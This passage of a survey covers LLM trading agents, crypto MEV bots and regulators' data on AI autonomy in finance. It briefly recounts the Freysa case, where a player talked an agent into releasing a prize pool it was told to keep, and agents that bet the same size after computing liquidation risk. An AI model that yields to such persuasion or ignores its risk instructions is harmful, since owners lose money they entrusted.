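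All the models also lost less from peak to trough than the buy-and-hold portfolio, which lost 15.2%. But keeping a tenth of that portfolio in cash would have reduced its loss to about 13.7%, close to what many of the models lost. In a separate comparison, every agent trailed the simple portfolio when the market fell in early 2025 and beat it when the market rose that summer. This pattern would fit agents that take more risk than the market. With 20 years of data, Li and colleagues found that their agents trailed in both rising and falling years.

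### Live contests

The best-known live contest is Alpha Arena, run by the American AI company Nof1. 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) describes two seasons in which models traded with real money without human intervention and the public could follow their gains and losses. In the first season, held in autumn 2025, six models got $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with a gain of about 22% in two and a half weeks. DeepSeek's model gained about 5%, and the other four lost between 30% and 63%.

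The models could borrow to enlarge their bets, which explains much of the spread in their results. With ten times leverage, a 5% price move against the bet loses half the stake. A model that happened to bet the right way early could therefore finish far ahead of another, even if neither was skilled.

In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave each language model $10,000 of simulated money to trade American shares. From 19 November 2025 to 9 January 2026, DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7% and GPT-5 lost 1.0%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained about 4.3%. The researchers call this a paradox because Claude and GPT-5 scored higher than DeepSeek on general tests of ability. They attribute the weaker returns to a tendency to repeat the market consensus.

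Luck is a simpler explanation. Suppose the gap between each portfolio's return and the index's has a volatility of 25% a year, which is plausible for a handful of technology shares. Over seven weeks, that is about 9 percentage points. If four models with no skill traded independently, the luckiest would on average beat the index by about 9 points. DeepSeek-V3 beat it by 10. Jiang and colleagues also attribute the poor results of Claude and GPT-5 to selling during an early fall in prices and then missing the recovery. A bad decision at one turning point is weak evidence of how a model would do at the next. In StockBench, DeepSeek-V3 returned 0.2%, less than buying and holding.

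*LiveTradeBench* (2025) reports a 50-day live test in shares and in prediction markets, where people trade contracts on events such as elections. Models that did well in one market didn't necessarily do well in the other, and high scores in general chatbot rankings didn't lead to better trading. It concludes that different markets need different abilities, but the models' results would also differ between markets if luck caused most of the differences in performance within each one.

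How long a contest must last to detect skill depends on the agent's Sharpe ratio. A trading record differs from zero by roughly its annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of its length in years, measured in standard errors. To reach two standard errors in seven weeks, an agent would need a Sharpe ratio of about 5.5, higher than the 4.57 that Kelly and colleagues' transformer reached before costs. In two and a half weeks it would need more than 9. An agent with a ratio of 1, which would be very good for a fund, would need about four years. Contests also have several entrants, and among six models without skill, the chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% level is about 26%.

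Two benchmarks take more account of these problems. *LiveOption* (2026) tested agents on options, whose value can change much faster than the price of the underlying share. The typical return was negative in every task. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only one difference in the trades around company earnings reports remained significant. When the researchers withheld information about the agents' current positions, the average maximum loss from peak to trough roughly tripled. That experiment is better than a profit ranking at identifying something an agent needs. *LiveMACE* (2026) also assesses how an agent reaches its decisions, in addition to how much it earns.

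### Six months of agents in use

Barton and colleagues had far more data than any contest because their company, DX Research Group, runs agents for customers. They studied two cryptocurrency systems. In DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 accounts traded customers' real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. The DXAP data cover June to August 2026, when about 100 agents were active at a time, mostly with $10,000 of simulated money at live prices.

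Neither system showed any ability to predict prices. Over four days in August, DXAP's agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, while a sample of private traders on the same exchange made money on 50%. Over a week, 15% of the agents' accounts were in profit, compared with 53% of the private traders'. The simulation favoured the agents, because it always filled their orders at the current price. These results are more believable because the company had a commercial reason to report better ones.

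The agents had lost $217,000 by late July, and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. A larger problem than fees was that the agents ignored risk when sizing their bets. Their median leverage was five times in both calm markets and the most volatile ones. In nearly half of their new trades, they worked out how far the price could move before the exchange closed the position, as their instructions required, and then bet the same amount anyway.

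Leverage depended mostly on a risk setting that the user chose, and the choice of what to buy depended partly on the software's design. The agents saw a list of the three contracts that had risen most, and they bought the third-biggest gainer about 1.75 times as often as the fourth-biggest, which was not listed. People therefore influenced these trades more than the word "autonomous" suggests, although nobody approved the individual orders. Automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have helped more than better instructions did. It would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position, though not by enough to make the agents profitable.

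In June 2026 Barton and colleagues also compared three models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on 416 recorded situations. On average, each model's choices fell short of the best available result by about 2.6 percentage points, and the averages differed by only about a hundredth of a point. When the researchers repeated situations in which the model had to trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of them and two Qwen models changed theirs in 90% to 95%. Claude Fable 5 was more consistent but didn't choose better, and it cost $204 to run, compared with $8 for one of the Qwen models.

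The comparison covers only seven days, and a frozen situation leaves a model little room to do its own research. A stronger model might gain more from writing and testing a trading program than from picking trades one at a time. *AlphaForgeBench* tests that kind of work. People can also inspect a finished program before it trades.

The same records show how easily luck can be mistaken for skill. Barton and colleagues ran identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart, and in one pair, one agent gained $21 while the other lost $88. They also found that trades opened on the same day tend to succeed or fail together, so treating each trade as independent had made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow, as if they had six times as much data. They had to retract three of their earlier findings.

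### Markets full of language models

If many investors used similar agents, the agents' trades could move prices together. Researchers have studied this in simulated markets. In 2025 Lopez-Lira built one where language models traded with one another through an order book. The models kept to the roles he gave them, such as value investor or market maker, and the market produced both sensible prices and bubbles. His results suggest that similar instructions could lead many agents to trade alike.

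In 2025 the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated a classic herding experiment using language models instead of people. Each trader gets an imperfect private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own hints than people do, and so followed the crowd less. But when told to maximise profit, they did follow the crowd when that was the best choice.

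In DX Terminal Pro, by contrast, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour on 1 March 2026. The two results are compatible because every trader in the Federal Reserve experiment had different information, whereas the DX agents all ran on the same model and saw much the same market data. Such agents can all buy at once without imitating each other or colluding in the way Dou and colleagues found in their simulation. Simonian (2026), in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, calls this danger algorithmic monoculture and recommends more diverse models. Private information might also help, but most customers of the same service won't have any.

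### Which agents may place orders

Some brokers accept orders from AI agents. Alpaca, an American brokerage for software developers, offers a connector that lets a customer's language model place orders. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to outside data and tools.

The largest American firms tightened their limits on outside AI agents in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), the broker Charles Schwab, which holds $13.3 trillion of customers' assets, blocks unauthorised agents that try to log in for customers. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm objects to outside agents using customers' passwords inside its systems, where it can't control them, but not to AI itself. Schwab plans its own MCP connection, which would let outside models read account balances and investment research but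 not transfer money. It is unclear whether they could trade shares.

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank won't let arbitrary outside agents into its systems, and customers who give an agent access to their accounts must take responsibility for it. Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital platform. Bank of America's chief executive wants a person to take part in authorising any payment out of an account.

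Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, adds Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley to the firms that restrict AI agents. Daly explains that when an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank can't easily tell whether the customer authorised what it does next. The head of the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for logging in, proposes a signed digital credential that would prove who had authorised the agent, for what and within which limits. A broker could then accept an agent's order for $500 of shares and refuse one for $50,000. American law doesn't yet fully settle who pays if an agent causes a loss.

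Forecasts differ between markets. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) quotes the head of the cryptocurrency data firm Nansen, who expects that by 2028 people will normally trade through agents instead of clicking buttons. Nansen's head has a commercial interest in the growth of cryptocurrency trading. The investment-firm traders St. Clair interviewed in November 2026 think agents are a long way from doing their jobs. Both forecasts could be right, since an agent that buys $500 of a token for its owner doesn't need to find a discreet seller for a million shares, as a trader at an investment firm might.

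The agents known to place orders unaided have controlled little money:

| System | Money | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | $10,000 of real money for each of six models | Orders without approval |
| DX Terminal Pro | 4,984 ether in 3,505 accounts, or about 1.4 ether each | Orders without approval, within users' settings |
| DXAP | Mostly simulated accounts of $10,000, with real positions of $14 to $2,000 | Orders without approval, within users' settings |
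| Schwab's planned connection | Customers' accounts | Can read balances and research but not transfer money |

DX Terminal Pro's agents traded about $20 million over the 21 days. Man Numeric's AlphaGPT may influence much larger sums, but it doesn't place orders. Private firms may run LLM agents with larger accounts without disclosing it, but few firms in the British survey expected agents to execute trades soon.

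## Bots and autonomous agents in cryptocurrency markets

A program can trade cryptocurrency without a broker, whereas one that trades shares needs an account with a broker, which checks who the customer is and can refuse an order. A blockchain is a shared record of who owns which tokens, kept by many computers, and it accepts any instruction with a valid digital signature. Any person or program with an account's private key, a long secret number stored in a wallet, can sign for the account, and the signature doesn't show which of them did. Blockchains also run day and night, so a bot with a key can trade at any time without anyone's approval.

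Most cryptocurrency trading takes place on centralised exchanges such as Coinbase and Binance, companies that hold their customers' tokens and run order books much like a stock exchange's. Decentralised exchanges (DEXs), which are programs on a blockchain, handle about 10% of spot trading worldwide, according to ESMA and the European Banking Authority.

### Prices set by a formula

Many DEXs use an automated market maker instead of an order book. Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019), in *Flash Boys 2.0*, describe it as a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, that holds reserves of two tokens and trades with anyone. Investors supply the reserves and earn a fee on each trade. A common pricing rule is

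xy = k

where x and y are the amounts of the two tokens in the pool. Fees aside, k stays the same from trade to trade. The price of the first token, measured in the second, is y/x.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and 2,000,000 USDC, a stablecoin, which is a token meant to stay worth one dollar. The pool's price is $2,000. If ETH rises to $2,040 on a centralised exchange, the pool's price stays at $2,000 until somebody trades with it. A bot can buy ETH from the pool until the two prices match:

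| | ETH in the pool | USDC in the pool | Pool price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | $2,000 |
| After | 990.148 | 2,019,901 | $2,040 |

The bot buys 9.852 ETH for about $19,901 and sells them on the other exchange for about $20,099, a gross profit of about $198. That profit comes from the investors who supplied the reserves. Their tokens are now worth $4,039,802, which is $198 less than the $4,040,000 they would have had by keeping the original 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC.

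If the pool charges a 0.3% fee, the bot makes the most profit, about $142, by buying only 8.36 ETH. Closing a price gap smaller than the fee isn't profitable, so the pool's price can stay slightly wrong.

### From searcher to validator

A blockchain processes trades in batches called blocks, which Ethereum adds every 12 seconds. When several bots find the same price gap, the profit goes to the one whose trade comes first. Daian and colleagues recorded bots on Ethereum competing to be first by offering higher fees. In one contest, a bot raised its offer by 15%, and a rival topped it about a twentieth of a second later. Whoever puts the trades in order can also take such profits directly. Daian and colleagues named this "miner extractable value", because miners did the ordering at the time. Validators have since replaced miners on Ethereum, and the usual term is now maximal extractable value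 (MEV).

Validators take turns adding blocks, but most leave the assembly to specialists:

1. A searcher runs bots that look for profitable trades and sends these to a builder, with a payment for a good place in the block.
2. The builder combines trades from searchers and ordinary users into the most valuable block it can, and offers the validator part of the proceeds.
3. The validator accepts the highest offer before seeing what the block contains.

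According to ESMA's *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), competition often forces searchers to pass on most of their revenue, sometimes 90% or more. At 90%, the bot in the example would keep $14 of its $142.

MEV comes mainly from three kinds of trade:

- **Arbitrage** exploits a price difference between two markets, as in the example.
- **Liquidation** exploits loans that have gone bad. Some smart contracts lend tokens against collateral. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay part of the loan and receive collateral worth slightly more.
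- **Sandwich trades** exploit a customer's pending order. A bot buys just before the customer, whose purchase pushes the price up further, and sells just afterwards. Without fees, a customer who spends $100,000 in the example pool gets 47.6 ETH, but only 45.4 if a bot has spent $50,000 there first.

Arbitrage and liquidation are partly useful because they keep prices aligned and loans covered, whereas a sandwich attack only makes the customer's trade more expensive. In conventional markets, a broker who traded ahead of a client this way would usually break the law, but ESMA found very few legal actions over MEV.

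If both trades in an arbitrage take place on the same blockchain, a bot can combine them in a single transaction, which the blockchain cancels entirely if either trade fails. That limits the bot's loss to the transaction fee without any broker's controls. The example bot doesn't have this protection, because it sells on a centralised exchange. If the price of ETH fell by 1% before the bot sold its 8.36 ETH, the bot would lose $171, more than its expected profit.

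### What the bots earn

Daian and colleagues counted at least $6 million of revenue from the simplest arbitrage trades up to 2019. Later estimates are far larger but hard to compare. ESMA cites a finding by the software developer Flashbots that Ethereum's validators received about $1.1 billion between September 2022 and June 2024. That figure includes ordinary users' fees and excludes what searchers and builders kept. The data firm EigenPhi estimated $963 million of MEV revenue and $417 million of profit from December 2022 to January 2025, but published little about its method.

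These sums are small compared with the trading that produced them. The Flashbots figure equals about 0.12% of the value traded on Ethereum's DEXs over the same period, but EigenPhi attributed nearly half of the exchanges' 2022 volume to MEV.

Arbitrage between centralised exchanges and DEXs is harder to measure, because only half of each trade appears on the blockchain. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) estimated the other half from Binance's prices in the seconds around each trade. By this estimate, 19 searchers extracted $233.8 million from 7.2 million trades between August 2023 and March 2025, or about $32 a trade before they paid the builders. Three searchers took about three-quarters of the total, and by early 2025 the three leaders handled 90% of the volume. Some searchers that worked exclusively with one builder paid it so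 much that they lost money, which can still make sense if the same firm owns both.

Sandwich trades persist even where users have tried to avoid them. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) studied trades on six blockchains between July 2023 and June 2026 that were sent by routes or under ordering rules meant to protect them. On Solana, one of Ethereum's main rivals, they found 28.0 million sandwiches by 8,631 bots, which made $345.2 million after fees, or about $12 per sandwich. On Ethereum, seven specialised bots carried out 30,607 sandwiches and made about $255,000. They found none on Arbitrum or Monad. The count includes only bots that carried out at least 100 sandwiches and profited from most of them, so it misses occasional attackers.

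Block building is even more concentrated than searching. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that no builder had more than 20% of the Ethereum market in late 2022, but by September 2024 two firms, Titan and Beaverbuild, together had 87.7%. BuilderNet, a shared system, later absorbed Beaverbuild's share and had about 25% of the market, according to *Boost+* (2026). On Binance's blockchain, two builders make over 87% of blocks, according to *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026).

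Exclusive deals help explain this concentration. Zhang and colleagues identified 75 streams of trades that went mainly to favoured builders and supplied 71% of builders' trading-related revenue. A new builder needs such streams to win blocks, but searchers prefer to send trades to builders that already win them. The leading builders kept their market share even when their income from exclusive streams varied, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the concentration to the auction system itself.

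### Bots' share of trading

Bots accounted for more than 73% of trading on Ethereum's DEXs in August 2025, their highest share that year, according to data from the exchange CEX.IO reported in *Spot ETH Trades Hit Record $519 Billion in August* (Omelchenko, 2025). *Who actually trades stablecoins on a DEX* (Curtis, 2026) puts the automated share of stablecoin trading on DEXs at about 65% on average between January 2025 and June 2026. That share fell to about 43% in June 2025, when many private traders entered the market, and then recovered.

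Curtis, who works for the blockchain analysis firm Crystal Intelligence, sorts addresses by behaviour. The automated ones trade on 26 to 28 days a month across six to 14 venues, while individuals typically trade on two or three days at one or two venues. In June 2026, 0.17% of the addresses on Ethereum and compatible blockchains handled 63% of the stablecoin volume. On Solana, 224 addresses handled 58%.

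The 65% automated share includes trades routed by aggregators, programs that split a customer's order among several pools to get a better price. Aggregators do much the same job as smart order routers in the stock market, so a person decided on some of the trades counted as automated.

Arbitrage alone can make up a large part of a pool's trading. In *Where Does MEV Really Come From?*, Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai (2026) studied September 2025 trading in one large pool of ETH and USDT, another dollar stablecoin. Standard detection rules classified about 31% of the pool's volume as arbitrage with centralised exchanges. The researchers' own mathematical model, which allows for sudden price jumps, predicted about 58%. They suspect that many unclassified trades are also arbitrage, but the model may overestimate the share because it assumes that a bot almost always trades when the price gap between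 the pool and the exchanges is large enough.

Bots can also use a blockchain heavily without trading much. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* reports that arbitrage bots used about 51% of the computation that users paid for on Base and 55% on Optimism in early 2025, but only 7% on Arbitrum. All three are cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum. Much of this computation went into attempts that found no profitable trade.

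### Why stablecoin figures are so large

Bot trades add to the total value of stablecoin transfers, which promoters often cite as evidence that people use stablecoins as money. For example, a bot might spend 19,901 USDC on ETH in one pool and sell the ETH for 20,099 USDC in another pool on the same blockchain. The blockchain would record about $40,000 of stablecoin transfers, although the bot made $198 and nobody paid for any goods. If the bot did this 100 times a day, it would add about $4 million to the daily total.

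*Stablecoin Payments* (Batra, Zevin and colleagues, 2026), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the data firm Allium, started with $62 trillion of stablecoin transfers in 2025. It removed about $50 trillion as bot activity, likely bot activity and internal transfers, and another $7.5 trillion as intermediate steps within transactions. Of the roughly $4.2 trillion left, only $350 billion to $550 billion looked like payments for goods and services, less than 1% of the original figure.

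This crude filter treats a wallet as a potential bot if it makes at least 1,000 transactions or moves at least $10 million in 30 days. A busy payroll company might also meet one of these thresholds, and a bot that stays below both can be counted as a person. Visa uses similar thresholds for its public dashboard, which also counts only the largest transfer in each transaction. Counting only the largest transfer would reduce the $40,000 in the example to $20,099 if the bot made both trades in one transaction.

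Nicolle (2024) reported that $149 billion of the $2.2 trillion in stablecoins transferred in April 2024, or about 7%, remained after Visa applied its filters. Rolfe, in *The Stablecoin Volume Illusion*, gives $1.1 trillion of $4.6 trillion, or 24%, for a more recent 30-day period. The share may have risen because people use stablecoins more, or because Visa changed how it classifies transfers.

### Hand-coded bots and language models

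Most of the bots behind these figures are probably conventional programs. The best size for an arbitrage trade follows from a formula, so a language model would mostly add delay. Some market makers on Solana change their prices many times a second, while the LLM agents that Barton and colleagues studied in the DX Terminal Pro system made a decision about every five minutes. Language models may have written some of the faster bots' code, and machine-learning models may supply some of their forecasts, but blockchain records don't show whether either is true.

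LLM agents' known trading is tiny by comparison. In spring 2026, decentralized exchanges handled roughly $45 billion a month on Ethereum and about the same on Solana, according to The Block's *Ethereum closes gap with Solana as DEX volumes converge near $45 billion* (2026). DX Terminal Pro's agents traded $20 million in three weeks, a pace that would amount to less than 0.1% of either blockchain's monthly total.

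Arbitrage bots and autonomous agents can both choose tokens, amounts and times without approval, but an agent's owner, unlike a bot's, can't work out beforehand what it will do at any given prices.

### Agents with their own wallets

The best-known early example is Truth Terminal, a language model that the New Zealand researcher Andy Ayrey set up in 2024 to post on the social network X. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin that summer. In October a stranger created a token called Goatseus Maximus, which Truth Terminal promoted in its posts, and admirers sent tokens to its wallet. As the tokens rose in price, the wallet was soon worth more than $1 million on paper. Ayrey controlled the wallet, and the model mainly wrote the posts. Truth Terminal's wealth came from a gift, donated tokens and publicity, so the case is not evidence that a language model can trade profitably.

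Freysa, another agent from 2024, had more direct authority over money but did not trade. Its developers ran it as a game in which players paid to send it messages, and those fees went into a prize pool. Freysa was instructed never to release the pool, but it could approve a transfer. That November, a player persuaded it to hand over about $47,000, an incident cited in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025). An agent that reads messages from strangers can therefore lose money without making a bad trade, and no bank can reverse a blockchain payment.

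DX Terminal Pro gave its agents much more to decide. Within their users' settings, the agents traded ether for any of 12 memecoins, tokens whose value comes mostly from jokes and publicity. Barton and colleagues report a median return of 0.492, meaning that the typical account lost about half its money, and only 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Yet users withdrew 92% of all the ether they had deposited, which is possible if larger accounts lost much less or left much of their ether untraded.

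Every trade cost 2.3% in fees, or about $460,000 on $20 million of trading, and the agents had to earn that back before their owners made anything. How owners set up their agents may also have mattered. The 87 who used only the settings and never the chat did best, with 41% of them in profit, but they were a small group and chose that method themselves.

Centralised exchanges now give agents access too. Since June 2026, Coinbase has let customers connect an AI agent that can trade and pay from their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Lets User Connects AI Agents to Trading Accounts* (2026). The agent can trade without holding the keys because Coinbase holds the tokens. On a blockchain, the owner has to build equivalent limits into the wallet or the agent's software. Those limits are hard to test, and *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) identifies a lack of secure test environments for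 agents that handle risky assets.

### What limits an agent with a wallet

Thin markets make large trades expensive. Without fees, buying 100 ETH from the example pool would cost about $222,000, or 11% more than at the starting price. Buying 500 ETH would cost $2 million, twice as much as at the starting price. Large sales push the price down, so Truth Terminal could not have sold a large holding of a little-traded token at the quoted price. Centralised exchanges have deeper markets. In August 2025, the largest of them traded $519 billion of ETH, compared with $74 billion of trading in all tokens on Ethereum's DEXs.

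An agent that holds stablecoins also depends on the companies that issue them. Circle, which issues USDC, and Tether, which issues USDT, can freeze the tokens at a particular address without the owner's private key. Curtis found that these two coins make up about 93% of stablecoin trading on DEXs. An agent can instead hold ether, which no issuer can freeze, but then its wealth rises and falls with the price of ether.

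Centralised exchanges generally check their customers' identity, and software can't pass such a check in its own name. An agent would need a person or company to open the exchange account for the arbitrage that Wu and colleagues measured, and usually to turn its profits into money in a bank. Curtis traced payments out of the busiest stablecoin bots' wallets and found that about 15% of the money went to accounts at exchanges such as Coinbase and Binance, which can ask who owns an account and block withdrawals.

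## What regulators' surveys find about AI authority

Hedge funds and trading firms disclose little about what their models may do without approval, but regulators can ask them. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey published by the Bank of England and the FCA on 26 October, found that only 2% of firms that answered the questions on AI agents had any with broad autonomy. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, found in 2023 that machine learning was part of at least 80% of the share and futures algorithms at four large trading firms. Both results can be right because the first measures how many firms have broadly autonomous AI agents, and the second measures how many algorithms use machine learning.

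### The British survey of 2026

DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies responded. Only 105 completed the full questionnaire, which contained the detailed questions about agents. The trading examples in this table are invented:

| Level of autonomy | Share of the 105 firms | Approximate number | What such an agent might do in trading |
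|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 80% | 84 | Recommends a share, and a manager decides |
| Execution within set rules | 46% | 48 | Sends the orders for a purchase that a manager has chosen |
| Conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 | Trades up to $1 million alone and asks for approval above that |
| Broad autonomy | 2% | 2 | Chooses shares and buys them while a person only monitors |

The percentages add up to more than 100% because a firm can have agents at several levels. A firm with 500 agents that make recommendations and one that executes orders counts once in each of the first two rows.

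Few of these agents trade. Firms mostly used them for office productivity and coding, and 16% used them to communicate automatically with customers. At most 9% of firms (about nine) used agents, or expected to within the next year, for sensitive actions such as placing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. Since 46% already had agents that execute actions, most of those actions must be something other than trades. The two firms with broadly autonomous agents may not use them for trading either.

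The figure is also imprecise because it is based on only two firms. Even if the 105 firms were a random sample of the industry, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

Most firms in the wider survey used some form of AI, and 56% of the systems they reported were generative AI. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that about 31% of systems were in operations and IT and that no other business area had more than 11%. Trading therefore accounted for at most about 11% of the systems, though a single trading system can control more money than hundreds of AI office assistants.

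### Two different 2% figures

The figure for full autonomy was also 2% in the previous British survey. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) is based on responses from 118 firms, including 50 British banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. The other 31 ranged from fund managers and brokers to lenders and exchanges.

These firms reported that 55% of their AI use cases involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, meaning the system could make a range of decisions but people oversaw the critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all use cases had fully autonomous decision-making. Another 2% used automation with "dynamic models", which may be similar to adaptive models.

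The two British figures can't show whether autonomy rose, fell or stayed the same, because the 2% from 2024 is a share of use cases and the 2% from 2026 is a share of firms. Suppose 100 firms have ten AI systems each, and 20 of the 1,000 systems are fully autonomous. That is 2% of systems, but the share of firms with an autonomous system could be anywhere from 2%, if two firms own all 20, to 20%, if 20 firms own one each.

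They also cover different technology. The 2024 figure includes every kind of AI. Gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, was the most common type of model, accounting for 32% of use cases. A model like this that blocks suspicious card payments without anyone's approval could count as fully autonomous in the 2024 survey, but a firm would probably not describe it as an agent in 2026.

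The number of fully autonomous systems can also grow quickly while their share stays constant. Firms rated 16% of their systems as highly material, or important to the business, in 2024 and about 7% in 2026, yet Wraight reports that the number of such systems rose. The total number of systems must therefore have more than doubled, partly because more firms responded. If 2% of all systems were still fully autonomous, their number would have more than doubled too.

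A few heavy users strongly affect figures given as shares of systems. In 2026, ten firms accounted for 43% of all reported systems, and almost half the firms had ten systems or fewer. One large bank could lower the industry's share of autonomous systems by installing hundreds of coding assistants, even if no model lost any authority.

### Learned models inside trading algorithms

The AFM looked more closely at trading in *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, for which it surveyed high-frequency firms in 2022 and then interviewed their specialists. According to its announcement, *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, the study included four large firms that trade with their own money. It covered only programs that make trading decisions themselves, mostly for market making and arbitrage, and left out execution algorithms.

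At these firms, 80% to 100% of the algorithms that traded shares and futures had a machine-learning component. It typically predicted a price from hundreds or thousands of inputs, such as recent price movements and the balance of buy and sell orders in the order book. In options trading, firms used machine learning more for estimating quantities such as volatility. The firms regularly updated the models' weights, so many of the models were adaptive.

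The AFM illustrates the role of such a model with a program that buys a share if it forecasts a higher price one second later. In one version, experienced traders write the forecasting rule, such as predicting a further rise if the price has gone up by more than 1% in ten seconds. In the other, a machine-learning model with 1,000 inputs makes the forecast. Both versions have the same instruction to buy after a positive forecast.

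The AFM calls the version with the learned model "implicitly" based on machine learning. In an "explicitly" based algorithm, the model itself picks the action, as in reinforcement learning. The AFM found no reinforcement learning at the four firms. Programmers had limited the programs in advance to sending, changing or cancelling orders.

A firm could therefore use machine learning in every trading algorithm and still truthfully tell the British regulators that it has no AI agents. The AFM noticed a similar problem in its interviews. A firm that answers "no" when asked whether it uses machine learning in trading might still answer "yes" when asked whether a learned model supplies its algorithms with a price or volatility estimate.

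However, a model that only predicts prices can have considerable authority. If a fixed rule turns every positive forecast into a purchase, the forecast determines whether the firm buys, and nobody approves the order. The AFM classifies the decision logic in this case as unchanged, although it acknowledges that one could see a fundamental change in how the algorithm decides. People still set order sizes and position limits, but within those limits a learned model may decide thousands of trades a day that a survey of agents would not count.

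The AFM's percentage is a share of algorithms, not of trades or money, so a firm where eight of ten algorithms use machine learning scores 80% even if the other two do most of its trading. The AFM warns that the results don't represent high-frequency trading in general.

A later Dutch survey, the AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), covered far more firms in less detail. It collected answers from 323 fund managers, trading firms and other institutions in the first half of 2025. Of the 36 firms that traded with their own money, 26 used AI or planned to within a year. Among those 26, 62% used it to predict prices and 65% to tune their trading algorithms. The other ten may have had no machine learning models, or may not have counted price forecasts as AI.

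Thirteen of the institutions reported using reinforcement learning. The published results don't show whether any of those programs placed orders, and the institutions were a much broader group than the four firms in the earlier study, so the results aren't evidence that reinforcement learning has spread in trading. Of the 323 institutions, 78% did not intend to introduce agents within a year. In a ranking of 15 everyday uses of AI in the AFM's *Trend Monitor 2026*, trading bots came twelfth and agents fourteenth.

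### Definitions and samples

The AFM took its definition of an agent from IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators. Under this definition, an agent is an AI system that can autonomously perform actions for a user with minimal or no human intervention. Taken literally, the definition includes a market-making program that uses a learned forecast to set its quotes, but a respondent who thinks only of language models would leave that program out.

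An American figure for autonomous agents is far higher than the British figure of 2%. CIO Dive, a trade publication, cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms, or about 58% of the total, gave them autonomy. If the alliance's definition of autonomy includes agents that execute actions within set rules, the gap is much smaller, because 46% of the British firms had such agents.

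The choice of firms to survey can matter just as much. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which 21% of financial and real estate firms had adopted AI. A few months earlier, the Bank of England and the FCA had found that 75% of their respondents had done so. Small firms use AI less, and the government's survey included property companies, while most respondents to the regulators' survey were banks and insurers.

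The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) surveyed firms and regulators around the world. Four in five firms use AI at some level, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*. The leading uses in the CCAF's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) are customer support (74%), fraud detection (58%) and credit risk modelling (54%).

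According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, more than half the firms in the Cambridge survey were experimenting with agents, and about 21% had moved beyond the pilot stage. Burges Salmon thinks most of these were probably financial technology companies whose products have rules and risk thresholds built in. Their agents might check loan applications rather than trade, so the 21% is weak evidence of how many firms use agents for trading.

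| Survey | Respondents | Unit | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2024 | 118 British financial firms | AI use cases | Fully autonomous decisions by any kind of AI | 2% |
| Bank of England, 2026 | 105 British financial firms | Firms | At least one broadly autonomous agent | 2% |
| AFM, 2023 | Four large Dutch trading firms | Share and futures algorithms | Any machine-learning component | 80–100% |
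| AFM, 2025 data | 323 Dutch institutions | Firms | No plans for agents within a year | 78% |
| CCAF, 2026 | Financial firms worldwide | Firms | Agents beyond the pilot stage | About 21% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 2026, in CIO Dive | Financial firms | Firms | Agents with some autonomy | About 58% |

Only the AFM's 2023 result is about trading in particular.

### Dependence on vendors

A firm's control over its AI also depends on who supplies the AI. Outside companies supplied 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 British survey, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among highly material systems, their share rose from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026.

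The 53% isn't a share of trading systems. Firms rate materiality themselves, by measures such as how much money or how many customers are involved. In 2024, the highly material uses were most common in general insurance, retail banking, and risk and compliance.

Firms know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight reports that 24% had deep knowledge of their vendors' systems and 77% of their own. For vendors' systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. If a fund's agent runs on a vendor's language model and the vendor replaces the model overnight, the agent may choose different shares the next morning, although nobody at the fund has changed its instructions. The fund's staff still hold decision 5, the limits and the power to stop a trade, but they may learn of the change only from the agent's orders.

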